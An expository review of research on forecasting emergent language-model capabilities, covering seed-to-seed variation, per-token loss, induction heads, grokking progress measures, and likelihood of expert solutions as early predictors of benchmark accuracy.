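Most plots of emergence show one training run at each model size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained the same small models many times with different seeds, to see how much the outcome varied by chance.

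The experiments used 250 seeds per model size for a counting task and 200 for addition. In the counting task, the model received two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and wrote out every number from the first to the second. It trained on sequences of length up to 30 and was tested on length 60. For addition, the training problems had up to 35 digits and the test problems had 40. The model wrote the sum backwards, starting with the last digit, and the problems included markers to help it line up the digits.

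At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer problems and one that mostly could not. As a result, one seed's scores could jump as model size increased while another's rose steadily, with the same data and settings. Using the same seed at two model sizes doesn't give the models related starting weights, so each curve is effectively a series of independent draws, and the seed that jumped was not special.

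Training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so to study MMLU, Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then trained the models further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. The main comparisons used 80 different reinitialisations. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored near 0%. At 10%, they split into one group near 0% and another at 25% or above. Above 20%, all of them scored around 25% or more. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reliably reached that level at 10%.

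For the last task, English question formation, they trained models from scratch with 80 seeds in each setting. The model has to turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb, but a simpler rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first. Every question in the training data was consistent with both rules. In one setting, the three-layer models' scores formed a single cluster around 70%, and few runs reached 100%. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%, because each model had learned one rule or the other.

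### The highest loss on any token

Exact match could have created these groups artificially, so Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous score. For each test sequence, they computed the loss on every correct token, given the correct tokens before it, and kept only the highest. They then averaged over the sequences:

error = average over sequences of max over i of [−log p(correct token i | correct tokens before it)]

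The highest value changes continuously as the token probabilities change, even when a different token becomes the worst one. So a jump in this score cannot come from a cutoff.

They chose the highest loss over the average because one wrong digit makes a sum wrong, and an average over many digits can hide it. Suppose a model gives 39 digits of a 40-digit answer a probability of 0.99 and the other digit 0.02. Its average loss is only 0.11, but its highest loss is 3.9. If that digit's probability also rises to 0.99, the average falls only from 0.11 to 0.01, while the highest loss falls from 3.9 to 0.01.

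The score is closely related to exact match. When the model samples its answer, the chance of getting the whole sequence right can't exceed the probability of the least likely correct token, which is exp(−highest loss). In this example, that chance is at most 2%. Under greedy decoding, the answer is always right if the highest loss is below log 2, or about 0.69, because every correct token then has a probability above one half.

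The addition runs still formed two clusters under this score. The failed counting runs were more spread out. Even at the size where the split was clearest, they made up only about a quarter of the counting runs and formed a broad bump instead of a narrow peak.

This is good evidence that the cutoff in exact match didn't create the groups. But the continuous score depends only on the token with the highest loss, so a model can improve on 39 digits out of 40 without changing its score. The addition and counting results therefore show clusters in the likelihood of the worst token, but the average per-token likelihood may not have been clustered.

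The MMLU experiment is a more direct test because Zhao and colleagues used ordinary negative log-likelihood. The 80 runs of the smaller Qwen model with 10% MMLU data still clustered. A dip test, which measures how far results depart from the closest distribution with a single peak, gave p < 0.001. If the runs came from such a distribution, a departure that large would occur less than once in a thousand experiments. The question-formation runs also remained clustered under this loss. On MMLU, the loss also revealed groups that accuracy had hidden, particularly among models that all scored near 0%.

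But the MMLU clusters mainly reflect whether models answered in a valid format. A model that understood the format and guessed would get about 25%, so a model scoring near 0% is failing to produce valid answers. The upper cluster starts at the level of guessing, where Du and colleagues' models stayed until they reached the threshold. The two papers therefore describe different jumps on the same benchmark, since Zhao and colleagues found one from invalid to valid answers and Du and colleagues found one from guessing to scoring above chance.

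### Does pretraining loss determine the outcome?

Across the same kind of runs, Zhao and colleagues found that the distribution of ordinary training loss had one smooth peak, without the two clusters seen in MMLU. This is hard to reconcile with Du and colleagues' claim that models with the same pretraining loss perform the same. Du and colleagues had only one run at each of their three main sizes, so they could not measure how much results varied with the seed.

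Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar variation after ordinary pretraining. This matters because replacing a model's last layers and briefly retraining it might exaggerate the role of chance. They tested Pythia models from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size, on simple skills such as repeating a string that had appeared earlier in the prompt. Some of the smaller models never learned to repeat the string, but all ten seeds did at 160 million and 410 million parameters.

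The correct token's probability stayed very small in these models and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints, so the jump doesn't depend on exact-match scoring. The log probability could still give an early signal, because a probability can rise a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in ten thousand, and still be very small.

Baherwani and colleagues scored one prompt at a time, because the same model learned different prompts of the same task at different points. A benchmark with thousands of questions averages over many such jumps. This may be why Du and colleagues' models scored so similarly at equal loss, even if chance determined when each model learned a particular skill.

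### How a gradual change in the odds looks like a jump

If runs either succeed or fail, the average score depends on two things:

average score = s × (average score of successful runs) + (1 − s) × (average score of failed runs)

Here s is the chance that a run succeeds. Suppose that successful runs always score 90%, failed runs score 0%, and s rises gradually with model size:

| Relative model size | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
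|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Average score over many runs | 4.5% | 18% | 45% | 72% | 85.5% |
| One possible series of single runs | 0% | 0% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A researcher who trains one model at each size never sees the gradual change in the second and third rows. With these odds, about 72% of such series start at 0%, jump once to 90% and stay there. Most of the others go up and down at least once. The jump is a real difference between two models, but the model size at which it occurs depends partly on chance.

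Zhao and colleagues' addition results are similar. The most common score jumped at a certain size, but the average score, the share of runs above 20% accuracy, and the average score of those runs mostly changed gradually. The main exception was between two and three layers, where successful runs appeared suddenly.

Zhao and colleagues interpret the size at which successful runs first appear as the minimum capacity needed to learn the task. For addition, that was three layers in one set of experiments and two attention heads per layer in the other. (An attention head is a component that selects which earlier tokens to use.) For counting, no single-layer model, however wide, could handle the longer sequences, although all were nearly perfect on the lengths seen in training. Above the minimum, a model can learn the general method, but most runs may still learn one that works only for familiar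 lengths. The first successful runs therefore appear at smaller sizes than the size at which a typical run succeeds.

### What a single large run can reveal

Rare successes at small sizes could give early warning, much as rare correct answers do in repeated sampling, but the developer has to repeat the training to find them. If 5% of training runs at a small size succeed, ten runs have a 40% chance of including at least one success, and a 90% chance requires about 45 runs.

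Whether this is practical depends on how the amount of training text scales with model size. In the invented example, 45 runs at size 1 would take nearly six times as much compute as one run at size 8 if every model trained on the same amount of text, but only about 70% as much if the amount of text grew in proportion to model size.

Even then, the warning would be a probability. A developer might learn that models of a certain size can acquire the skill and that their chances seem to be improving, but not whether the one large model they can afford will acquire it. If that model fails, a second run at the same size with another seed might succeed, so a single negative test is weak evidence of what other models of that size can do.

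Extrapolating the chance of success is also risky. When Zhao and colleagues made their counting models wider at a fixed depth, the average score fell before it rose again. Successful runs kept improving, but over part of the range fewer runs succeeded. They argue that forecasters need to predict both the chance of success and the performance of a successful run, but they did not use small models to forecast either for a larger one. Their largest language model had 1.5 billion parameters, and it's unknown whether much larger models' results vary as much with the random seed.

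## Does likelihood give warning within a single training run?

A developer who can afford only one large run can still test its checkpoints, and pretraining loss is the easiest thing to measure. In the best-studied cases, loss gave little warning. It either dropped while the new ability was forming or stayed flat until just before the ability appeared. In two of these cases, a measurement of the network's internals changed much earlier, but researchers knew what to measure because they had already worked out how networks solve the task.

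### How averaging hides a jump

Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on some skill, and learning the skill cuts the loss on those tokens by 3 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural), which makes each correct token about 20 times as likely. Average loss over all tokens still falls by only 0.0003 nats. If individual token losses have a standard deviation of 3 nats, a test on 10 million tokens measures the average with a standard error of about 0.001, three times the size of the drop. Testing checkpoints from before and after the model learns the skill on the same tokens removes much of this noise, but the difference in loss still includes the effect of everything else the model learned in between.

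An evaluator who knows which tokens to look at can measure the loss on those tokens alone and see the full 3 nats. This may still come too late to be a warning, because that loss could fall all at once.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that most of pretraining works this way. They suppose that a model learns a long list of separate skills and facts, which they call quanta. A model has either learned a quantum or it hasn't, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. The fraction of tokens that depend on the k-th quantum follows a power law:

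p(k) ∝ k^(−(α+1))

Learning a quantum cuts the loss on its tokens from b to a. Once the model has learned the first n quanta, only the tokens that depend on later ones still have the higher loss:

average loss = a + (b − a) × Σ p(k) over all k > n ≈ a + constant × n^(−α)

The tail of a power law sums to another power law, so the average loss falls smoothly even though the loss on each token drops in a single step. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and the familiar scaling law follows. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the same model to training that repeats a limited set of text, where the number of unique tokens limits how many rare skills a language model can learn.

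If the quantization model is right, likelihood can't give early warning of a new skill, because the loss on that skill's tokens stays at b until the language model learns it, and average loss falls throughout training regardless. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting from frequency instead, by estimating how often a skill would help to predict the training text. In their account of training on fresh text, the number of steps needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often the skill is used. If a model learned a skill used on one token in 1,000 after 2 billion tokens, it should learn an equally hard skill used on one in 10,000 after about 20 billion. They didn't test such a forecast, and it isn't clear how to count the uses of a skill that no model has yet.

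They did build a dataset that behaves as the theory predicts. It mixed 500 parity problems, in which a network must determine whether certain bits in a string add up to an odd or an even number, and some problems came up much more often than others. A small network's loss on each problem stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came at different times, and the average loss over all 500 problems fell smoothly.

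Real language models fit the theory less neatly. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of several sizes on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but on most it fell across several sizes. They call these tokens polygenic, after traits that depend on many genes, and suggest that several quanta contribute to each prediction. The loss would also fall gradually if learning didn't happen in discrete steps, and Michaud and colleagues say that assuming it does is probably their riskiest assumption. They had only one run at each size, so chance differences between seeds might explain some of the sharp drops.

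The difference matters for early warning because, when a token's loss falls in several stages, the earlier drops give some notice of the last. But the Pythia curves compare finished models of different sizes, so they can't show how much notice a developer would get during one run.

### When loss drops along with the ability

The clearest jump in ordinary pretraining comes from induction heads. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If "Dursleys" has already appeared in a passage, the head helps the model finish the name after "Durs". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tracked these heads through the training of 34 transformers and measured how much each model benefits from context by comparing its loss at the 500th token of a text with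 its loss at the 50th.

In models with more than one layer, the difference was less than 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion training tokens. It reached about 0.4 by 5 billion tokens and stayed there for the rest of training. The induction heads formed in the same window, and the average loss briefly fell more steeply than before or after. None of this happened in one-layer models, which can't form induction heads.

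A new ability rarely shows up in average loss. This one did because repeated text is so common, and Olsson and colleagues note that the emergence of arithmetic would be microscopic on the same curve. Even here, the average hid that some predictions improved while others got worse. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at finishing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

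Olsson and colleagues also tested whether the heads caused the improvement. When they changed the architecture so that a single layer could form the same mechanism, one-layer models learned to use context too, and deeper models learned to do so earlier. Removing the heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of the benefit of context. For large models, the evidence is only that the heads formed at about the same time as the improvement, and about 15 checkpoints per run are too few to show which came first.

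Likelihood therefore changed at the same time as the ability, and the earlier loss curve gave no sign that the change was coming. A developer who noticed the curve steepening as soon as it began, at 2.5 billion tokens, would have had a lead time of at most 2 before the change was complete.

Experiments on artificial tasks suggest another way to predict the timing. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) confirmed in a small controlled setting that the sudden fall in loss comes when the induction circuit forms. Using a minimal task and a modified transformer, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the time the circuit takes to form grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time. Even if this rule held more widely, a developer would need to have seen the heads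 form in one run to estimate when they will form in another.

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, found a sequence of events that comes closer to a warning. They trained BERT, a masked language model, which fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. (Its likelihoods are therefore not quite the per-token likelihoods of a model that sees only the preceding text.) They followed its grammar in two ways:

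- An internal score measured how often attention heads linked a word to the word it grammatically depends on. For each type of grammatical relation, the researchers used whichever head did this best.
- A benchmark called BLiMP measured grammatical ability from outside. It has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, and the model has to give "These patients do respect themselves" a higher likelihood than the same sentence ending in "himself".

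The loss dropped steeply at around 20,000 to 30,000 training steps in all three runs. The internal score spiked as the drop began and then levelled off while the loss kept falling. BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply during the second part of the drop. The jumps remained when Chen and colleagues used continuous measures.

If the drop began at step 20,000 and grammatical ability arrived near step 30,000, the lead time was at most 1.5. In practice it would be shorter, because Chen and colleagues locate a sudden change by comparing the slope before and after it, which requires some later checkpoints. With a 5,000-step comparison, the warning would come at step 25,000 and the lead time would be 1.2.

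A sudden drop in loss also doesn't identify what the model is learning. Chen and colleagues trained other versions of BERT with a penalty or a reward for grammatical attention. The penalised model had a sudden improvement in loss at around 6,000 steps, well before the usual one, but it never had the spike in the internal score. After 100,000 steps the results were:

| Version of BERT | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
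|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 74% |
| Reward for grammatical attention | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalty for grammatical attention | 2.02 | 67% |

Anyone who compared the last two models by loss would have guessed wrong about which was better at grammar.

### When something inside the network moves first

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on a parity problem, which is to tell whether a hidden set of k bits in a random string of n bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. A network that uses only two of three relevant bits does no better than chance. Most of the networks stayed at chance for a long time and then improved very quickly, and the loss curve had the same long plateau as the error rate.

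Barak and colleagues argue that training does not find the answer by random search. If it did, no measurement could give any warning. Random search would also sometimes succeed early, but they saw no early successes in a million runs. Runs that began with the same weights tended to succeed at about the same time, even when they trained on different random examples. The starting weights seem to determine much of the timing, although nobody can predict it from them without training the network.

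Barak and colleagues' main measure of hidden progress was the largest change in any single weight since the start of training. It rose steadily while loss and accuracy were flat. According to their theory, this happens because the gradient, which determines how training adjusts each weight, is slightly different for the relevant bits from the start. Training amplifies that difference long before it affects many answers.

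They solved the equations for an idealised network that divides the input into k blocks, each with one relevant bit, and multiplies together a weighted sum from each block. If all the weights start at 1, the weight w on each relevant bit grows as:

dw/dt = w^(k−1)

For k = 3, the solution is w = 1/(1 − t), with time measured so that the weight would become infinite at t = 1. The weights on the other bits stay at 1. With 100 bits in each block, the approximate accuracy is:

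| Share of the time elapsed | 0 | 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on each relevant bit | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 50.0% | 50.2% | 51.5% | 66% | 94% | 100% |

The relevant weights have doubled by the halfway point, when accuracy is only 50.2%. Because 1/w falls linearly and reaches zero at t = 1, someone who knew the equation could use the first half of training to forecast when the jump would come, with a lead time of about 2. This is the closest any of these cases comes to a real forecast, but it requires a task simple enough for the equation to have an exact solution.

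Waiting for accuracy to improve would give much less notice on larger problems. Barak and colleagues prove that, as the blocks get longer, the idealised network spends nearly all of training with an error rate of at least 49%. Accuracy does rise slightly during this plateau. Distinguishing 50.2% accuracy from 50% takes about 250,000 test strings, which a computer can generate easily. Some of the progress is therefore hidden only because an ordinary test uses too few strings.

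Internal measures also moved well ahead of the score in grokking, where a model learns the general rule long after memorising the training examples. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported this delay. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what happens inside a one-layer transformer during it.

Their network learned addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap round to zero at 113, as hours do on a clock. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. After training, it represented each number as a position on a circle and added by rotating. For every possible answer c to a + b, it computed roughly this score:

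score(c) ≈ Σ cos(2πf(a + b − c)/113), summed over five frequencies f

The five waves reinforce each other at the right answer, where every cosine equals 1, and partly cancel at wrong answers. Their frequencies in the main run were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues computed two losses at the earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss uses only the part of the output at those frequencies, while excluded loss is measured on the training examples with that part removed from the output. Restricted loss falls as the general method improves, and excluded loss rises as the network stops relying on memory.

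| Epochs (passes through the training pairs) | Loss on new pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The general method was forming for thousands of epochs while likelihood on new pairs barely moved. It took over only in the last phase, when weight decay, a training rule that shrinks the weights, removed what the network had memorised. If a developer had recognised the change at epoch 1,400, the lead time to the drop at epoch 9,400 would have been a factor of nearly 7. That is an upper limit, because the restricted loss began to fall only after epoch 1,400.

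### Could anyone have chosen the measure in advance?

Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. That is what happened with grokking, where the restricted and excluded losses need the five frequencies from the end of the run. The other measures need less:

| Measure | What the evaluator has to know |
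|---|---|
| Induction-head score | What an induction head does |
| Grammatical attention in BERT | The grammar of the test sentences |
| Largest weight change in the parity network | The starting weights |
| Restricted and excluded loss | The frequencies used by the finished network |
| Sum of squared weights in the grokking network | Nothing beyond the current weights |

Measures that can be computed without knowing the mechanism are the least specific. In the grokking run, the sum of squared weights fell smoothly while the general method was forming, and anyone could have plotted it at the time. But weight decay is designed to shrink weights, so the falling sum would have given a developer no particular reason to expect a new ability. In the parity network, the largest weight change rose differently when the network trained on random labels, so this measure can show that the network is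 finding a pattern, but not which one.

The measures for induction heads and grammar are more useful because researchers can reuse them. Earlier research on finished BERT models had found the grammatical attention heads, and Chen and colleagues then looked for them in new runs. A developer could do the same with a mechanism found in an earlier model. This doesn't help with an ability that no model has had before, where a warning would be most valuable, because there is no finished mechanism to study.

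A steady rise is also not enough to predict when the jump will happen. Nanda and colleagues write that they had no general way of knowing in advance how far their measures must move before it does, and they leave that to future work.

### Splitting the loss by token and direction

Researchers can also look for jumps without choosing a skill to test in advance. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, begin by recording each token's loss separately and grouping tokens whose loss curves have similar shapes. Tokens that improve at the same moment may depend on the same new skill.

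Some tokens need several skills, so Kangaslahti and colleagues also split each token's loss by direction in the space of the model's weights. Between two checkpoints the weights move a short distance, and the change in loss is roughly:

change in loss on a token ≈ Σ over directions (slope of its loss in that direction × movement in that direction)

The POLCA method adds a correction for curvature and uses the directions in which the model's loss curves most sharply. It then groups the tokens again, one direction at a time.

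One test of POLCA used a small transformer that was learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer, but not the sums that require carrying a one. In the best group from the ordinary curves, 51% of tokens involved a carry, compared with 97% in the best POLCA group. The comparison favours POLCA somewhat, because it forms groups in dozens of directions and so has more chances of producing one made up mostly of carries. But one of its top two directions gave a group with 90% carries, which is hard to attribute to luck.

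About 36% of the POLCA groups changed suddenly after the average loss had levelled off, compared with none of the groups from the ordinary loss curves. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, POLCA found groups such as "to" and "from" after a sentence's first clause, which also had sudden changes that the ordinary loss curves didn't show.

These hidden breakthroughs aren't necessarily jumps in ability. A token's loss can drop sharply in one direction while its total loss falls smoothly, in which case the model's predictions improve smoothly too. Kangaslahti and colleagues also apply the method retrospectively. They collect directions from checkpoints throughout the run and discard any direction in which average loss didn't fall by the end. A developer could collect directions only from the checkpoints so far, but Kangaslahti and colleagues don't test whether a change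 in one direction comes before a gain on any benchmark.

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, claim to have found a sudden reorganisation that appears in neither the training loss nor the validation loss. They trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, then examined the words in its output, including their average length and how many were correctly spelled. Several of these statistics changed together when fragments gave way to real words.

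All-or-nothing scoring could produce much of this result. A word is correct only if every character is, so a count of correct words has the same built-in threshold as exact match, even though Hong and Hong describe their statistics as continuous. The statistics also describe what the model already writes, so a sudden change in them would show a developer that the ability had arrived but would give no advance warning.

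### From toy models to language-model pretraining

The induction-head result generalises best, because Olsson and colleagues saw the same bump in models of many sizes and on a second dataset. But induction is unusually easy to detect in the loss, since few skills affect so many tokens. The BERT runs also used real text, and the same pattern appeared in an independently trained set of BERT models. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such jumps might disappear with a better architecture or training settings.

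Parity resembles pretraining in that the network sees new examples at every step and can't simply memorise them. But the plateau is probably more extreme than in most language tasks, where partial knowledge usually makes the right token a little more likely. The plateau also depends on the network's design, since error fell steadily from the start in two of the designs that Barak and colleagues tried. They leave open how many real tasks contain parity-like searches.

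Grokking experiments are less similar to ordinary language model training. Nanda and colleagues trained their network on the same few thousand examples thousands of times, whereas developers usually train language models on far more text with far less repetition. When Nanda's group gave the network enough data, the long gap between training and test performance disappeared, although both losses still fell sharply after a delay. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from the arithmetic tasks where it was first seen. So grokking isn't confined to toy problems, but it depends heavily on how the network is trained.

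The most relevant evidence on single tokens in ordinary language models is still Baherwani and colleagues' finding that the probability of a copied token stayed tiny and then jumped between neighbouring checkpoints. Checkpoint spacing limits what we can learn from such a jump. Kangaslahti and colleagues measured their small models every 20 steps, but say this may be too expensive for larger ones. If a developer saves a checkpoint only when the number of training tokens doubles, a warning with a lead time of 1.2 will usually fall between two checkpoints.

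## Does scoring expert solutions give an earlier signal?

Evaluators can measure the likelihood a model assigns to an expert's written solution even if the model can't solve the problem. A solution may contain hundreds of tokens, each with its own likelihood, so this score can show progress that a right-or-wrong score misses. Researchers have used such scores to rank models and training datasets and to predict accuracy on ordinary question-answering benchmarks, but not yet to forecast an abrupt gain.

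### Which text to score

An expert's written solution is specific to the task and contains many steps to score. Loss on general text combines everything a model has learned, and very little web text resembles the steps of a physics problem. Loss on a short final answer, such as "C", gives only one measurement per question, and it shows how well the model guesses straight after reading the question, not whether it could follow the reasoning. With a written solution, the evaluator scores each token given the expert's earlier tokens, so a mistake by the model at the second step doesn't affect the measurement of the third.

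Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, compared these choices using a 1-billion-parameter model and a 13-billion-parameter one. They took 15 checkpoints of each, from 250 billion to 3.75 trillion training tokens, and fitted curves that convert a measurement on the small model into the large model's score after the same number of tokens. The table gives the average R² over six benchmarks, which is the share of the variation in the large model's score that the curve accounts for:

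| Measurement on the small model | Average R² |
|---|---|
| Its own benchmark score | 0.30 |
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.19 |
| Loss on the benchmark's reference answer | 0.49 |
| Loss on a stronger model's written reasoning | 0.87 |
| The same loss, weighted by the stronger model's confidence in each token | 0.87 |

The last row is their own method, rBridge. Its weights are meant to favour essential steps over formatting, but they raised the average R² only from 0.867 to 0.874, so nearly all of the improvement came from the choice of text.

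That improvement came almost entirely from three benchmarks with short answers. On ARC Challenge, CommonsenseQA and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), R² rose from 0.14–0.21 to about 0.9 or higher. The other three benchmarks already have worked solutions or programs as reference answers. The stronger model's reasoning helped a little on GSM8K, made no difference on MATH500 and was slightly worse on HumanEval.

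These R² values don't measure forecasting skill. Both models improved as they processed more text, so any quantity that rises steadily during training would fit well, probably including the number of tokens processed. Fitting the curves also required the large model's scores from across the whole run.

### Eighty statistics from one pass

Average loss on a solution can still hide improvement on the tokens that matter most. Suppose a solution has 300 tokens. Ten are decisive, and the other 290 have a loss of 0.1 each. If the model's probability for each decisive token rises from 0.1 to 0.3, its chance of producing all ten rises from one in 10 billion to about one in 170,000, an increase no ordinary test would detect. The average loss falls only from 0.17 to 0.14. A slightly worse fit to the expert's style, adding 0.04 to the loss on each of the other tokens, would cancel that gain.

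Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, therefore compute several statistics at every token and give some tokens more weight than others. The model processes the problem and the expert's solution in a single forward pass, without writing anything. At each token of the solution, they record ten statistics:

| Statistic | Meaning |
|---|---|
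| Cross-entropy loss | −log p(expert's token) |
| Top-k accuracy, for k = 1, 2, 3 and 5 | Whether the expert's token is among the model's k likeliest tokens |
| Entropy | How widely the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary |
| Rank | The position of the expert's token when the vocabulary is sorted by probability |
| Reciprocal rank | 1 / rank |
| Margin | Probability of the likeliest token minus that of the expert's token |
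| Wrong-confidence | Probability of the likeliest token if it differs from the expert's, and 0 otherwise |

They combine each statistic with each of eight weightings, which gives 80 scores. One weighting treats all tokens equally. Two depend on the probability p of the expert's token, with weights of p or 1 − p. Two use the entropy in the same way, and two use how common the token is in the solutions. The last favours tokens whose loss is close to the solution's average. For a solution of T tokens, each score is:

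score = s × Σ (m(t) × w(t)) / Σ w(t), summed over t = 1 to T

Here m(t) is the statistic at token t, w(t) is its weight, and s is +1 or −1, chosen so that a higher score means a better model. Patel and colleagues then average over all the problems. In the 300-token example, weighting the loss by 1 − p makes it fall by half, from 0.64 to 0.32, instead of by a fifth.

The calculation took less than five minutes per test on four GPUs, while generating answers to 100 problems took about two hours. Patel and colleagues used only the last 1,000 tokens of each solution because this worked better than using the whole solution. They also kept solutions that reached a wrong answer.

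All of the "experts" were language models. Human solutions would work the same way, and they would be the only option for a problem that no model can solve, but the experiments didn't test them.

### Ranking finished models

In their first test, Patel and colleagues ranked 18 reasoning models, from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, on six hard benchmarks in competition maths, graduate science, programming and professional knowledge. They took the solutions from three large open models. They chose or fitted their scores on four of the benchmarks, using a random 60% of the models, and then tested the ranking of all 18 models on the other two benchmarks.

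| Method | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Loss on general web text | 0.36 |
| rBridge | 0.33 |
| Best single score on the four known benchmarks | 0.54 |
| Weighted sum of three scores | 0.78 |
| Learned combination of all 80 scores | 0.81 |

The 0.81 is impressive for held-out benchmarks, but it doesn't reflect likelihood alone. On MMLU-Pro, plain loss on the expert solutions had a rank correlation of only 0.27 with accuracy, about half that of loss on general web text (0.52). Koh and colleagues had found expert text far more informative, but they compared checkpoints trained on the same data, whereas Patel and colleagues compared models from different developers. Each developer's further training changes how a model phrases its reasoning, which may affect its loss on another model's solution as much as its ability does.

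The learned combination also needs known scores on other benchmarks. When Patel and colleagues used only one benchmark to choose the scores, the correlation fell to between 0.36 and 0.70, depending on how many models they included. They did not compare against a baseline using parameter count, which might do fairly well across such a wide range of model sizes. Twelve of the 18 models and one of the three experts were built on versions of Qwen, so some of the agreement could reflect a shared style.

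### Ranking training data

Magnusson and colleagues trained the DataDecide models on 25 datasets, which allows a cleaner comparison because only the data and the model size change. They measure decision accuracy, the share of dataset pairs for which a small experiment correctly predicts which dataset gives the better 1-billion-parameter model. Guessing would get 50%, while ranking the datasets by the benchmark accuracy of 150-million-parameter models gets about 80%.

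Likelihood helps when the small models are too weak for the benchmark. When Magnusson and colleagues scored the small models by the likelihood of the reference program, decision accuracy on two sets of programming problems rose from roughly chance to about 80%. Likelihood barely helped on two sets of maths problems. But the small models' likelihoods on those problems did predict, more than 80% of the time, which dataset would give the 1-billion-parameter model the higher likelihood. Likelihood was therefore predictable across scale, but accuracy was hard to predict from it.

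Using rBridge with models under 100 million parameters, Koh and colleagues reached a decision accuracy of 80.8%, averaged over ARC Challenge and CommonsenseQA. Patel and colleagues predicted how 25 datasets would rank by average accuracy on ten benchmarks and ordered more than 85% of pairs correctly, using models that took about 1/100,000 of the target model's training compute. Ranking by the small models' own accuracy needed roughly 10,000 times as much compute to do as well. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs, so 85% accuracy still leaves 45 in the wrong order. The 85% figure is probably also somewhat optimistic, because it comes from the score that did best of the 80 on this test.

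That best score was top-5 accuracy with extra weight on common tokens. But when Patel and colleagues looked for the three scores that together best ranked the 18 reasoning models, the same score entered the combination with a negative sign. Accuracy on common tokens may show which tiny models have learned ordinary language, but nearly every large reasoning model has already learned it. A developer therefore can't expect one statistic to work at every stage.

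Ranking datasets is also much easier than predicting when a score will jump. If a small experiment favours dataset A over dataset B, the prediction counts as correct whether the large models score 27% and 26% or 70% and 26%.

Jumps can also make the ranking wrong. If dataset A gives better results at small model sizes but dataset B's score jumps first, their order reverses, and an experiment at a single size can't be used to predict this. Magnusson and colleagues found that trends crossed frequently. They also tried eight methods that extrapolate from several model sizes, but for the same compute, none chose datasets more accurately than the single-size ranking did.

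Koh and colleagues came closer to forecasting an actual score. They trained 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models on one dataset, fitted a curve to predict the large model's accuracy from the small model's rBridge loss, and applied that curve to a second dataset. The predictions for the 7-billion-parameter model trained on the second dataset missed by 0.04 to 1.4 percentage points on four benchmarks and by 9.7 on CommonsenseQA. The average error was 2.5 points, compared with 5.0 from assuming that this model would score the same as the first, so the small model added useful information. But the method needs a large model that already has the ability, so it can't give the first warning of a new ability.

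### Forecasting accuracy later in a run

Patel and colleagues also tested forecasts within one training run, using checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They fitted curves to checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps and predicted accuracy at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. For each benchmark, they chose one of the 80 scores by checking which extrapolated best from the first half of the early checkpoints to the second half. The errors, in percentage points, were:

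| Benchmark | Expert-solution score | Loss on general text | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| WinoGrande | 1.0 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| ARC Challenge | 2.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| SocialIQA | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| PIQA | 2.9 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| BoolQ | 3.7 | 11.1 | 3.4 |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
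| Average | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

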